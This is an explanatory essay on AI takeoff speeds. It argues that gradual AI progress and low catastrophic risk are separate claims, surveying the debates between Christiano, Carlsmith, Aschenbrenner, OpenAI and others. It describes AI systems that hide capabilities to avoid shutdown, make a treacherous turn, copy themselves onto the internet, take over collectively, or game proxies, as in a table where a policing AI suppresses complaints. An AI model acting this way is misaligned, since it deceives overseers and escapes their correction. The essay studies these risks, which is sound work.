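# Why gradual AI progress and low catastrophic risk are separate claims

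## What continuous takeoff means and how it came to suggest low risk

AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Researchers and forecasters have argued since at least 2008 about how it will unfold. Some expect one project to leap far ahead of all earlier ones, perhaps within days. Others expect continuous takeoff, a long run of systems that are each a bit better than the last. Whether the arrival of such systems will end in catastrophe is a separate question, but people have often assumed that if AI advances without sudden jumps, humanity will probably be fine. Paul Christiano, the AI safety researcher who has done the most to argue for continuous takeoff, does not share that assumption.

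An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. In an AI takeover, AI systems that do not share human values govern the world, whether or not people die. The two overlap, but a war fought with AI-designed weapons could kill everyone without any AI governing the world.

Most of the worry about takeover comes from the problem of alignment. Some writers call an AI "aligned" if it produces good outcomes. Intent alignment is narrower and requires only that the system is trying to do what its operators want. Such a system can still be incompetent, and its operators can still want terrible things. Alignment tractability is how likely developers are to achieve intent alignment in time, with trade-offs they will accept. Institutional response is what companies, governments and the public do once signs of danger appear. Alignment tractability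 and institutional response are both distinct from how smoothly AI improves.

### Continuous does not mean slow

Matthew Barnett's *Misconceptions about continuous takeoff* (2019) defines continuous takeoff as a scenario in which powerful AI develops roughly as one would expect from extrapolating past progress, and no single project suddenly builds something much more competent than any project before it. In a discontinuous takeoff, one system or project jumps far beyond what earlier trends implied. A gradualist is someone who expects a continuous takeoff, whatever they think of the risk.

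AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* roughly measures the size of a jump in years of past progress. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, a system with something like the full range of human abilities.) If the best score on a task has risen by one point a year and a new system adds ten points overnight, the jump is about ten years. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the history of technology for clues about AI, found that large jumps are extremely rare across all technologies. It saw no convincing reason to expect AI to be an exception, though it called the question open.

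Continuous takeoff can be fast or slow. Barnett's example is the generative adversarial network, or GAN, a kind of image generator in which one network makes pictures and another tries to tell them from real ones. In 2014 GANs produced poor black-and-white pictures of faces, and by late 2018 they produced nearly photorealistic ones. The progress over those four years was continuous, because each paper improved a little on the last one and used more computing power, and no project made a huge leap.

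Part of the confusion comes from an older vocabulary that classified takeoffs by duration. According to AI Impacts, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* used "slow" for a takeoff lasting decades or centuries, "moderate" for months or years, and "fast" for minutes to days. Christiano later used "slow" to mean smooth. A smooth two-year takeoff is therefore slow by Christiano's definition but moderate by Bostrom's, and a newcomer who hears "slow" will likely think of neither definition.

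A smooth takeoff could even take less calendar time than an abrupt one, the blogger Raemon argues in *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”*. In a smooth takeoff, AI systems help build better AI systems throughout, whereas in an abrupt one nobody seriously applies AI to AI development until near the end, so early progress happens at human speed. Raemon only weakly expects smooth takeoffs to be faster on average. A reader who replied to the post had taken "slow takeoff" as a reason for optimism, because people would have time to fix things as AI grew more powerful.

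A gradual takeoff could still be short. The researcher Tom Davidson modelled the growth of computing power and AI research, and predicted about three years between AI that can do 20 percent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them. Clearly superhuman systems would follow within another year. In his review of the model, *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, the blogger Scott Alexander compared this kind of takeoff to the face of Mount Everest, where every point is only slightly higher than the one next to it but skiing down would still be dangerous.

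### A test in terms of world output

Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, wanted a definition that people could bet on. He called a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. He also gave a companion version, with an eight-year doubling before a two-year one. Output that doubles in four years grows about 19 percent a year (1.19⁴ ≈ 2), and output that doubles in one year grows 100 percent. World output now doubles about every 25 years, or grows a little under 3 percent a year. Takeoff is therefore slow, by the first version, if the world economy spends a few years growing at around 19 percent on its way from 3 percent to 100.

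A world can pass this test and still go through a few years of upheaval. If output grows by 19 percent a year for four years and then doubles in the fifth, the takeoff counts as slow even though the economy has quadrupled in five years.

Critics object that world output is a poor measure of AI progress. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned of AI catastrophe, responds to Christiano's essay in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021). He expects output to stay on trend until an AI is powerful enough to break the trend, at which point he expects the world to end. Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* gives two reasons AI progress might not show up in output figures. Regulators might keep self-driving cars off the road until after AI has advanced from driving cars to superintelligence. An AI might also hide its capabilities if it expects humans to switch it off when they discover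 them.

The measure can mislead even without regulators or deception. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* argues that AI could improve steadily for years while remaining too small a part of the economy to noticeably affect total output. Christiano answered with a simple model in which AI is a perfect substitute for human labour, so that total output is human output plus AI output, and AI output triples every year. World output first doubles within a year when AI output goes from equalling human output to three times human output, taking the total from 2 units to 4. Four years before that year began, AI output was 1/81 of human output, so the total rose from just over 1 unit to 2 over those four years. Ordinary growth in human output pushes that rise past a full doubling, so this world narrowly passes the test.

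If AI output instead grows tenfold every year, just as smoothly, the first one-year doubling of world output begins when AI produces only an eighth as much as humans do. This world fails the test badly, even though AI output never jumps or abruptly speeds up.

So a person can expect the technology to progress gradually and still be unsure about the output test, as Christiano was. When he wrote the essay, he gave a 30 percent chance that the world would fail the test. In his reply to the post, he raised that to 40 to 50 percent, with nearly all of the probability on worlds close to the boundary. He expected some factors that the simple model omits to make a gradual rise in output more likely. For instance, humans and AI systems may be more productive together than separately, and factories and computers take time to build.

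### How rejecting the jump came to look like rejecting the risk

The early arguments for AI risk relied on a sudden jump in AI abilities. In a 2008 debate, the economist Robin Hanson expected something like the Industrial Revolution, while Yudkowsky expected AI to reach superintelligence within a few hours to a few years. Yudkowsky also expected AI to destroy the world, so the idea of a jump became linked with the idea of catastrophe. Bostrom's book kept that link. Adamczewski's *A shift in arguments for AI risk* identifies three claims in the book that depend on a jump: that one system could gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough for one actor to dominate all others; that nobody could solve alignment by trial and error; and that there would likely be a "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well while it is weak and turns on its operators once they cannot stop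 it. In his 2018 talk *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, the researcher Ben Garfinkel found that the standard disaster story in the published work also began with a massive jump in the abilities of a single system. By then, Christiano and Katja Grace of AI Impacts had published their doubts about such jumps. Someone who knew only the published case for catastrophe and found those doubts convincing would no longer have accepted its first premise.

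But an argument's conclusion can still be true when one of its premises is false. Even if a sudden jump in AI capabilities would be dangerous, it doesn't follow that there is no danger without one. Similarly, a fire would destroy a stack of papers, but ruling out a fire doesn't make them safe, because a burst pipe could ruin them too.

Garfinkel himself did not reason this way. He concluded that the published arguments were not decisive, but he still thought AI safety and governance more promising than most other things one might work on. He also warned of "justification drift", in which a community's interest in AI stays constant while its reasons keep changing, which may be a sign of motivated reasoning. This is a fair criticism of people who stopped expecting a sudden jump in AI capabilities but stayed worried, particularly since, as Adamczewski notes, they had generally made their newer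 arguments in less detail. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* (2020) describes the change more mildly, as a loss of confidence in the jump specifically rather than a change in basic assumptions. Either way, suspicion about why people hold a view is a reason to examine their arguments closely, but it cannot show that the arguments fail.

A decisive strategic advantage depends on the distance between the most capable AI system and the next most capable. If progress is continuous, that distance may stay small while the distance between AI systems as a group and humans grows without limit. A comment on Adamczewski's article makes this distinction. Small differences between AI systems are therefore only limited comfort to anyone worried about the gap between humans and machines, which leaves room for the newer arguments.

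Doubts about a sudden jump should still lower the total risk somewhat, because a jump is one route to catastrophe. The total risk is the chance of a jump times the risk if there is one, plus the chance of no jump times the risk if there is none. If, for example, the risk after a jump is 70 percent and the risk without one is 5 percent, lowering the estimated chance of a jump from 50 percent to 10 lowers the total from 37.5 percent to 11.5. If the risk without a jump is instead 40 percent, the same change lowers the total from 55 percent to 43. The two results differ only because of the risk assumed under smooth progress, which doubts about a jump don't help estimate.

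The 70 percent is a real estimate (the other numbers are made up). It comes from Rohin Shah, in *Why AI risk might be solved without additional intervention from longtermists*, a newsletter about four researchers, including Shah, who were optimistic about AI. Shah gave about a 90 percent chance that AI would not cause an existential catastrophe even without extra effort from longtermists, people who give special weight to the far future. He named his belief in gradual takeoff as his biggest disagreement with the pessimists, and put the chance of doom at 70 percent if takeoff were discontinuous, though he said he found that world very confusing. Whether progress is gradual therefore matters a great deal to his estimate, but he explains his optimism by what people will do. He expects them to see problems in advance and solve them, because nobody wants to build an unaligned AI.

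The looser version of the inference persists. In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The reviewer Clara Collier objected that its core premise needs "a pretty radical discontinuity" between the first AGI and earlier systems, and she restated the point in reply to *Contra Collier on IABIED*. This is a reasonable kind of objection to one scenario. The philosopher William MacAskill also criticised the book, and *A Reply to MacAskill on “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* interpreted his criticism as pointing towards the conclusion that all would be well as long as the trendlines in AI capabilities did not change. MacAskill answered that this was not his view, an example of how critics can attribute the inference to people who have not made it.

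### What the inference needs

Gradual progress can support a conclusion of low risk, but only when combined with other assumptions. Barnett gives part of the argument, which assumes that some AI systems will pretend to be aligned and then defect. If the first such system might suddenly overtake the rest of civilisation, its designers have to get its values right the first time. If each system is only slightly better than the last, people can use the previous generation of AI to watch the new one, and can catch and shut down the systems that defect. On this view, a failure would look more like a bad product launch, such as that of Windows Vista, than like world domination.

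For that to add up to safety, all of the following have to hold:

1. AI progress is gradual.
2. Weaker systems show the same faults that would make stronger ones dangerous, and show them first.
3. Developers can fix those faults.
4. Companies and governments apply the fixes.
5. No single actor or AI gains control in the meantime.

Gradual progress guarantees that weaker systems will exist, but not that they will misbehave in an informative way. The hope is that they will provide a warning shot, a harmful but recoverable AI failure that shows a larger danger. An influence-seeking system would not provide one early on, because it would behave well for as long as doing so won it resources and control that it could use later. Yudkowsky gives an example of how a gradual increase in ability can produce an abrupt change in behaviour. An AI that can hide 95 percent of the meaning of its actions from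 its operators does nothing suspicious, because it would get caught, but it acts once it can hide all of it.

Whether a fix is possible depends on how tractable alignment is, and whether it is used depends on how institutions respond. On control, Barnett himself points out that a continuous takeoff allows large differences in power. Rifles got slightly better each decade, with no sudden breakthrough that he could find, but the nations rich enough to manufacture them still held a large strategic advantage over those that were not.

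Readers can easily pass from the first claim on the list to the third or fourth without noticing. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* explains that the company once saw the arrival of AGI as a single discontinuous moment and now sees it as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. OpenAI concludes that the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one. It does not say that the risk is small. It lists the undermining of human control among the possible failures, and it is wary of assuming that current training methods will produce aligned systems by default. Still, its method works only if people can learn something about the next system from the current one, and continuity alone does not guarantee that. MIRI's *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"*, a signed piece from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute that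 represents only its author's views, questions the word "continuous". OpenAI expects AI to start transforming the world within a few years, and to make it more different from today's world than today's is from that of the 1500s. A change that large might well follow a trend, but being able to predict it would not make it manageable.

Because the inference depends on every item on the list, doubts about the items compound. Someone who is certain that progress will be gradual, and who gives each of the other four claims an 80 percent chance assuming the ones before it hold, should put the chance that all five hold at about 41 percent. The other 59 percent includes cases where things go well for another reason, such as AI systems turning out to have no dangerous faults, so it is not the probability of catastrophe.

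## The case that gradual progress keeps the risk low

Most people who argue that gradual progress keeps the risk low expect someone to stop a dangerous AI system while it is still weak enough to stop. Some rely on the developer to do this, some on rival AI systems and armies, and some on regulators and cautious customers.

### Handling faults as they arise

Barnett's comparison with Windows Vista assumes that developers can shut down faulty AI systems as they appear. *Misconceptions about continuous takeoff* contrasts this with extreme caution, in which developers try to ensure that no AI system ever lies about its intentions. Barnett thinks this caution is less necessary in a continuous takeoff because no single system will have more power than all earlier projects combined.

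Barnett applies the same reasoning to AI systems that improve themselves. The mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than any human at designing machines would set off an "intelligence explosion" and leave human intelligence far behind. Barnett replies that slightly weaker machines will also exist by then, so the machine's advantage over humans and those machines together will be modest. He accepts that a modest advantage can compound into a large one, but notes that economies also grow by compounding, without any one project surging ahead.

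All of this assumes that the earlier AI systems are on the humans' side. If they have the same fault as the new system, they may be useless as monitors, or even harmful. The argument also depends on faults appearing in time and on operators being willing to shut down a system that may be making them money.

Vista was a recoverable failure partly because customers could keep using the previous version of Windows. A company or an army that has reorganised itself around a faulty AI system might find it much harder to go back. Barnett acknowledges important differences between today's products and future AGI. He concludes that if a continuous takeoff is likely, researchers should concentrate on problems that people fundamentally can't solve as they come up, and he does not claim that there are no such problems.

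### Rivals that keep each other in check

A misaligned AI might also face opposition from people and machines its developer does not control. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith wrote a report estimating the chance that power-seeking AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who reviewed the report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, thought humanity would find it much easier to correct such systems than Carlsmith supposed (*Alignment report reviewer questions*, 2021).

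Carlsmith's report is about AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and they understand the world well enough to see what they could gain from having power over people. Carlsmith worries that some of them will seek power in ways nobody intended.

Aschenbrenner expected these systems to appear in a world already full of other advanced AI. He saw human society as a collection of "depraved agents" that competition keeps in check. His main example was China, which he described as very misaligned and probably power-seeking, with the brainpower of 1.4 billion people and the world's second largest military. He was quite worried about China, but he thought competition and correction were generally very good at containing such agents, and he expected them to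 contain a misaligned AI too.

He thought specialised cyber-defence AIs would block the system's hacking. People could also tell one AI to fight another, which he didn't expect to be very hard even if alignment was hard. If a rogue system needed more computing power, the US Navy could intercept chip shipments, and missiles could destroy its data centres. He also thought a frightening failure that humans survived might lead to a moratorium on such systems, during which narrower AI could help solve alignment.

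In his view, a catastrophe would require either a sudden jump, which he called "foom", or long-run, correlated deception. In the second case, many AI systems would seem harmless through years of testing and use, people would gradually hand them control of the economy and the armed forces, and the systems would then turn on humanity together. He found this implausible because rival countries would have to put very similar systems in charge of their militaries, and all the systems would have to keep up the deception from the beginning, despite many opportunities for one of them to slip up or defect.

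So even Aschenbrenner's case needs more than the absence of a sudden jump. It also requires that AI systems built by different people for different purposes don't go wrong in the same way, and that society reacts when one does go wrong. He was confident that society would react, because he thought people were already far too cautious about new technology. The United States had stopped using the Johnson & Johnson vaccine during a pandemic over extremely rare side effects. No country had run human challenge trials in 2020, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine sooner, even though he thought such trials could have sped up deployment by six months or more. Carlsmith agreed that this caution was somewhat reassuring, but pointed to gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous, as an example of too little caution.

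#### Carlsmith's replies

Carlsmith replies in the same document. His most important reply is that humans can lose control to AI systems collectively, even if no single system takes over the world. He compares this to the position of chimpanzees, who are at humanity's mercy even though no single human has taken over the world and humans constantly compete with each other and hold each other in check.

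He also describes a toy example in which many powerful AI systems each try to maximise clicks on a different website. The systems are evenly matched, so none can defeat the others, but humans can no longer compete with any of them, and the world ends up organised around clicks. A balance of power among AI systems protects people only if people are strong enough to be part of it. The China example has the same weakness, because the rival states that contain China are run by humans, so humans stay in charge whichever state becomes dominant.

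Carlsmith saw two ways for humans to remain competitive. They could build aligned AI systems as capable as the misaligned ones, with trade-offs developers will accept. Otherwise they would have to rely on other advantages, such as existing military strength, control of computing power and AI tools that don't make their own plans. He thought these other advantages would help only temporarily at best if AI kept getting more capable, and he guessed that this was his main disagreement with Aschenbrenner.

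Carlsmith was also less reassured by the variety of AI systems, which can fail together without conspiring. If nobody knows how to build an aligned system of this kind, everyone who builds one will build a misaligned one. The same could happen if people know how to align AI but the method is too expensive or only works on weaker systems. He expected a lot of deception in a world like this, but he didn't expect all the systems to coordinate it from the start.

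An AI could also gain some of its power without humans voluntarily handing it over. It might copy itself onto the internet, make money and improve its own abilities, and the world might never deal with it. Carlsmith did not assume, as Aschenbrenner seemed to, that humans would correct every power grab short of world takeover.

Carlsmith also doubted several of the specific defences. Getting a misaligned AI to fight another one in a way its owners are happy with requires much of the control they had already failed to achieve, and owners who want their AI to win will be tempted to give it more resources and autonomy. Cutting off computing power may not help much once a system exists, because running it takes far less computing power than training it. The moratorium would require an AI that could scare the whole world into stopping but could not succeed in taking power, and he suspected that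 few systems would fall in that range.

He did find some comfort in slower takeoffs with many competing systems, where he expected complicated trade and bargaining between humans and AI systems that were not yet overwhelmingly powerful, rather than a united bloc of AIs against humanity. His reply shows that competition among AIs is not enough to keep humans safe, but it doesn't show that humans would lose. The outcome depends on how well humans can keep up, which neither of them could demonstrate.

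#### How much of the disagreement is about correction

Carlsmith had broken his estimate into six claims, and Aschenbrenner gave his own probability for each.

| Claim, assuming the ones above it are true | Carlsmith | Aschenbrenner |
|---|---|---|
| By 2070, it is possible and affordable to build these systems | 65% | 25% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 80% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 40% |
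| Some systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all humans permanently lose power | 40% | 20% |
| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 50% |
| All six | about 5% | about 0.5% |

Aschenbrenner's total is about a tenth of Carlsmith's, but his confidence in correction, in the fifth row, accounts for only a factor of two. His doubt that anyone will be able to build these systems by 2070 accounts for a factor of 2.6. Nearly another factor of two comes from the last row, because he argues that losing power to AI might not be so bad. He thought humans would fight hard against a badly misaligned AI, so any AI they allowed to take over would probably be only slightly misaligned, for example by maximising GDP and neglecting opera. He also thought AI might well end up with better values than humans. Carlsmith disagreed with both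 points and expected that in most of these cases people would want to stop what was happening but be unable to.

If Aschenbrenner used Carlsmith's 65 percent for the first claim, his total would be about 1.3 percent. He also accepted a 65 percent chance of a trillion dollars of damage if the first three claims held, so he was not predicting that AI development would go smoothly. Carlsmith's own estimate was very uncertain, with a low of around 0.1 percent and a high of around 40 percent.

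Aschenbrenner's review gives his views as of July 2021. He was more alarmed in his 2024 essay series, *Situational Awareness*, where he expected AI to automate AI research within a few years. He called controlling AI systems much smarter than humans an unsolved but solvable problem, and warned that things could easily go wrong during a rapid intelligence explosion.

### Releasing systems step by step

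OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) uses the benefits of gradual progress to justify releasing a series of increasingly powerful systems. It argues that a gradual transition to AGI is better than a sudden one because it gives people, policymakers and institutions time to understand what is happening, adapt the economy and write regulations. These releases are supposed to provide practice while the stakes are still fairly low, so that nobody has to get everything right on the first try.

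Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that many at the company thought the safest combination was for AGI to arrive soon and then take off slowly. The case for moving early is that waiting might make the takeoff faster, even though it would seem to leave more time to prepare. Two outsiders tried to reconstruct this reasoning in *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, though neither was fully convinced by it. They agree that a long wait followed by a slow takeoff would be safer still, if people could choose it.

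One reason is "compute overhang", computing power that developers could use for AI but have not yet used. If developers stop training large systems for several years while chips keep improving, the next one to train a large system can scale up all at once. Using the computing power as it becomes available might avoid that jump. Another reason is that only a handful of companies were then at the frontier, all Western and most openly concerned about AI risk, so they might coordinate more easily than a larger and more varied group would later.

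The case also depends on time during takeoff being more useful than time before it. This is plausible for safety research, because researchers can experiment on powerful systems instead of guessing what they will be like. Regulation also often follows problems that people can already see. But none of this helps unless alignment is feasible in the time available. The hope is that each generation of AI can help align the next, since judging alignment research may be much easier than doing it. The two outsiders said they understood this part least, because it mostly depends on how hard alignment is.

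A commenter on the post objected that companies can't choose a slow takeoff, because takeoff speed depends mostly on the technology. They can, however, speed up development. The commenter imagined that in a world with a fast takeoff and very hard alignment, acceleration would reduce the chance of survival from 1 percent to zero. In a world where overhangs matter and alignment is merely tricky, it might raise the chance from 5 percent to 50. These numbers are guesses, but the same policy could be very good or slightly harmful depending on facts about AI that the company doesn't control.

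OpenAI at first held back GPT-2, an early text-generating model, because of concerns about malicious use. By 2025 it had reassessed that decision in light of the idea that AI progress is continuous. It said such caution makes sense if AGI will arrive in a sudden jump, because developers must then treat current systems as more dangerous than they seem. *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* quotes the company calling the steady growth in the usefulness of AI models "an advantage for safety".

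Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, accused the company of rewriting its history. According to Fortune (2025), he argued that the new account subtly pushed OpenAI towards releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. Two companies could both believe in gradual progress, yet one might hold a model back on a reasonable suspicion while the other might release it unless someone proved it was dangerous. Learning from each system makes the next one safer only if the company is willing to act before the evidence is conclusive.

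The method has worked in at least one case. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model that could work on difficult problems for a long time. Staff saw new kinds of failure that existing tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access, built new tests, improved the model's alignment, and began monitoring its whole course of action before restoring limited access. The company said the experience reinforced the value of iterative deployment, its name for releasing systems step by step and learning from each release.

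This is roughly what Barnett predicted. The fault showed up before it did irreparable damage, and the developer responded. The example supports public release less clearly, because OpenAI found these failures while only its own staff were using the model. A model that hid its faults until it had more access would also be a much harder case.

In 2023 OpenAI said it would operate as if the risks were existential and would significantly change its plans for continuous deployment if the balance of benefits and dangers shifted. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* calls the risks of superintelligent systems "potentially catastrophic" and raises the possibility that the whole field should slow down as AI gets closer to improving itself.

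### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are more sceptical of the danger. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world a great deal but took decades to do it. They distinguish between inventing better AI methods, turning those methods into products, and getting people and organisations to use them. Even if the methods improve quickly, the later steps can be slow.

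Electric power is the main historical example in this argument. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first central generating station, electricity did little for productivity. Productivity rose only after factory owners redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and managed workers. Self-driving cars also took more than two decades of development, because companies could not safely put huge numbers of unreliable cars on the road to collect data.

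Narayanan and Kapoor expect the effects of AI to be gradual, which is different from expecting a continuous takeoff. They accept that AI methods could improve suddenly, and say their argument would hold even if progress in methods sped up without limit. A sudden advance in the laboratory would therefore not refute them, as long as the rest of the world was slow to use it.

They also claim that people can keep control of very capable AI. They expect AI capabilities to keep increasing indefinitely but distinguish capability from power, meaning the ability to change one's environment. They want to prevent AI systems from gaining dangerous amounts of power, rather than rely on alignment to make powerful systems behave well. Companies can audit and monitor the systems, give them only the access they need for a task, and build in mechanisms that shut them down if something goes wrong.

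They think companies will have good reasons to keep AI under control, because poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be profitable. Before a company trusts a system with important decisions, it will try the system on less important ones. Suppose it tells a robot to fetch paperclips from the store as quickly as possible, and the robot ignores traffic laws or steals the paperclips. The company would shut the robot down and redesign it long before letting it run anything important.

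An AI that behaves well during tests in order to misbehave later would get past this filter. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as important, but only as an engineering problem. Developers can inspect the inside of a system and use other AI to detect deception, and defences elsewhere can limit the damage if developers miss it. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that nobody yet knows whether the true risk is zero and that research might settle the question. They don't put a probability on the risk.

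Narayanan and Kapoor also recognise limits to their argument. Safety and commercial success have often gone together for self-driving cars, and Cruise fell behind Waymo partly because it lost its licence. Social media went less well, because it was hard to prove what harm the recommendation algorithms were causing, and regulators were slow to act. They expect some uses of AI to resemble self-driving cars and others to resemble social media. They leave military AI out of their analysis, although Aschenbrenner's argument depends heavily on what militaries would do.

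Slow adoption does not protect against deliberate misuse, either. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan point out that an attacker can cause harm without waiting for a large organisation to change how it works. For these risks they rely on resilience, the ability of society to withstand attacks and recover from them. They want, for example, better protection for schools, hospitals and power grids, and better screening of synthetic DNA orders. They also call the US government's record on resilience underwhelming. An AI that escaped and took power for itself, as Carlsmith imagined, would not have to wait for organisations to adopt it either. Narayanan and Kapoor propose much the same defences against it, so their optimism depends partly on work that governments still have to do.

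#### A reply from people who also expect smooth progress

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, disputes both that adoption will be slow and that people will stay in control of AI. It comes from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI becomes superhuman within a few years. It argues that the most aggressive users set the pace of adoption, while Narayanan and Kapoor look mainly at cautious institutions. Hospitals may take years to approve an AI tool for diagnosing sepsis, but the reply cites a study in which 76 percent of doctors were already using ChatGPT to help with clinical decisions.

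The AI Futures Project argues that the most important early users of AI are the companies that build it. These companies can use each new model immediately to speed up their research, so slow adoption by factories and hospitals would not stop AI from becoming much more capable. This is a strong reply to the electricity comparison, because a generator could not design a better generator. But it assumes that real-world testing and data will not slow the research, and Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that.

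The writers agree that control is useful while AI is close to human level, and that it could give people time to find a better solution. They doubt it would work against AI far more capable than people. Ordinary cybersecurity assumes that defenders know who is on their side. For example, people don't have to worry that their spam filter is secretly working against them. An intelligence agency can't assume this about its staff, so it has to check their loyalty however good its computer security is. The writers think the same will be true of very capable AI, so they want alignment as well as control.

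They also say that "there are no discontinuities in our model". The two sides later wrote Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025) together. In it, the *AI 2027* team expects progress to be continuous but to accelerate rapidly once AI automates AI research, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect the need for real-world feedback to slow progress down. The two sides therefore disagree about the danger even though neither forecast depends on a sudden jump.

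Narayanan and Kapoor also agreed that their view would no longer be useful if "strong AGI" was developed and deployed within the next decade. The joint article defines strong AGI as AI that can do virtually everything the best humans can, but faster and cheaper. Both sides said that alignment was unsolved and that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned. Narayanan and Kapoor are confident because they expect people to limit what such systems can do.

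In *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a later critic makes the related point that slow adoption of AI reflects how institutions behave and is weak evidence of what AI will eventually be able to do. A transformation could take decades and still be unlike any earlier one.

### What the optimists add to gradual progress

In 2019, AI Impacts interviewed Shah and three other researchers, who gave broadly similar reasons for optimism. The Alignment Newsletter lists three. The first, and the only one that concerns discontinuity, is that the researchers were unconvinced by the traditional arguments for AI risk and thought sudden jumps were unlikely. They also expected alignment to become easier once there were powerful AI systems to study, and they expected the wider machine learning community to try to fix the problem as the evidence for it grew.

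Shah's case still depends on gradual progress. He said that several of his other arguments would be quite weak in a discontinuous takeoff. But a pessimist could agree with him about takeoff and still doubt that researchers would respond to warning signs as well as he expects.

None of these people infers safety from gradual progress alone. Barnett comes closest, because he says little about why the AI systems doing the monitoring would be trustworthy, but he claims only that gradual progress makes it easier to deal with problems as they arise. The others also openly rely on rivals who keep AI in check, a company that learns from its mistakes, or institutions that limit what AI can do.

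## Gradual loss of control in "What failure looks like"

Christiano expects progress to be gradual, and he also wrote one of the best-known accounts of how gradual progress could end in disaster. *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) gives a two-part account of failure in which AI has already spread widely through business and government by the time people lose control. He thought failure would probably not look like the familiar picture of AI catastrophe, in which a powerful and malicious system surprises its creators and quickly gains a decisive advantage over everyone else.

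The post, published on the forum LessWrong in March 2019, describes what happens if people fail to solve intent alignment. In the comments, he said his median outcome was that people solve it well enough to avoid catastrophe.

Christiano thought fast progress would make these problems worse. With a fast enough takeoff, they would play out inside a single AI laboratory, and the result would look more like the familiar picture of AI catastrophe. But he also wrote, "I'm scared even if we have several years". When the commenter Wei Dai listed other ways things could go wrong, Christiano explained that he had stayed close to business as usual so that people could separate objections to the idea that there is any risk from objections to factors that would increase it, such as a fast takeoff or a war.

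### Goals that are easy to measure

Part I is about the difference between goals that are easy to measure and those that are not. Suppose a campaigner wants Bob to vote for Alice. The campaigner can try many ways of persuading Bob and keep what works, or model his behaviour and search for the action that will win his vote. Both methods work for any goal that people can easily measure over a short time.

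Helping Bob work out whether he *should* vote for Alice is harder. The answer depends on whether her victory would help create the kind of society he wants, and no quick experiment can show that. Anyone helping him has to understand what they are doing and why it will turn out well. It is also easier to raise someone's reported satisfaction with life than to help them live a good one, and easier to increase their wealth on paper than their real control over resources.

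Machine learning widens this gap because it can try a huge number of strategies and keep the ones that score best. For now, people can still steer society by thinking and talking about the future they want. Christiano expects human reasoning to grow weaker compared with systems trained by trial and error, until those systems and their measurable goals determine where society goes.

The researcher Tobias Baumann objected that people and organisations already pursue whatever is easy to measure, and that a general intelligence should be able to pursue other goals too. Christiano agreed that AI need not be limited to easily measured goals, but he thought this was the most likely problem because machine learning largely means trying many things and doing more of what works. He added that, in a real sense, overcoming this limit would require solving alignment. Baumann is probably right that an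 advanced AI could understand a goal such as public safety, but its developers still have to score its behaviour during training, and they can only score what they can observe.

People will therefore give AI systems proxies, measurable stand-ins for what they care about. Christiano expects the proxies to work at first and later diverge from the real goals. In his scenario, companies measure the value they deliver by their profits, and eventually they make those profits mostly by manipulating customers, capturing regulators, extortion and theft. Investors who want to improve the world end up with advisers who manipulate them into thinking they have done so. New laws mainly convince people that the government is dealing with their problems, while making the real problems harder to see.

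### Reported crime and actual crime

Another of Christiano's examples is law enforcement, which at first reduces complaints and increases how secure people say they feel, but eventually hides its failures, suppresses complaints, and coerces and manipulates citizens. He doesn't describe the steps in between, but we can use an imaginary city to illustrate how they could happen.

The city has 10,000 crimes a year, and victims report half of them. It puts an AI system in charge of policing and scores it on reported crime, because nobody can directly count the crimes that victims don't report.

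| What the system does | Actual crimes | Share reported | Reported crimes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 10,000 | 50% | 5,000 |
| Sends patrols where they are most useful | 8,000 | 50% | 4,000 |
| Makes the crime report form longer | 8,000 | 40% | 3,200 |
| Moves officers from patrols to talking victims out of complaining | 9,000 | 30% | 2,700 |

The patrols and the longer form each reduce reported crime by 20 percent, so they score the same, although only the patrols prevent any crimes. In the last row, actual crime rises while reported crime keeps falling.

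The longer form comes from Donald Hobson's comment on Christiano's post. Hobson thought people would quickly realise what the system was doing and would have to correct it many times before it found a method they didn't notice. Christiano also expects people to catch such tricks for a while, improve the proxies and add restrictions. The city might forbid changes to the form and start surveying residents about how safe they feel. The system could then raise its score by filling the local news with stories about arrests so that people feel safe. Each correction removes a trick people have noticed, so more and more of the remaining tricks are ones they can't see.

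Hobson was less worried than Christiano because he thought mistrust after several major failures would slow the use of such systems. He expected them to be about as well aligned as modern capitalism. But he was describing AI that can only learn to avoid a mistake by making it, usually several times and in public. A system that could predict which tricks people would notice might never cause the outcry he was counting on.

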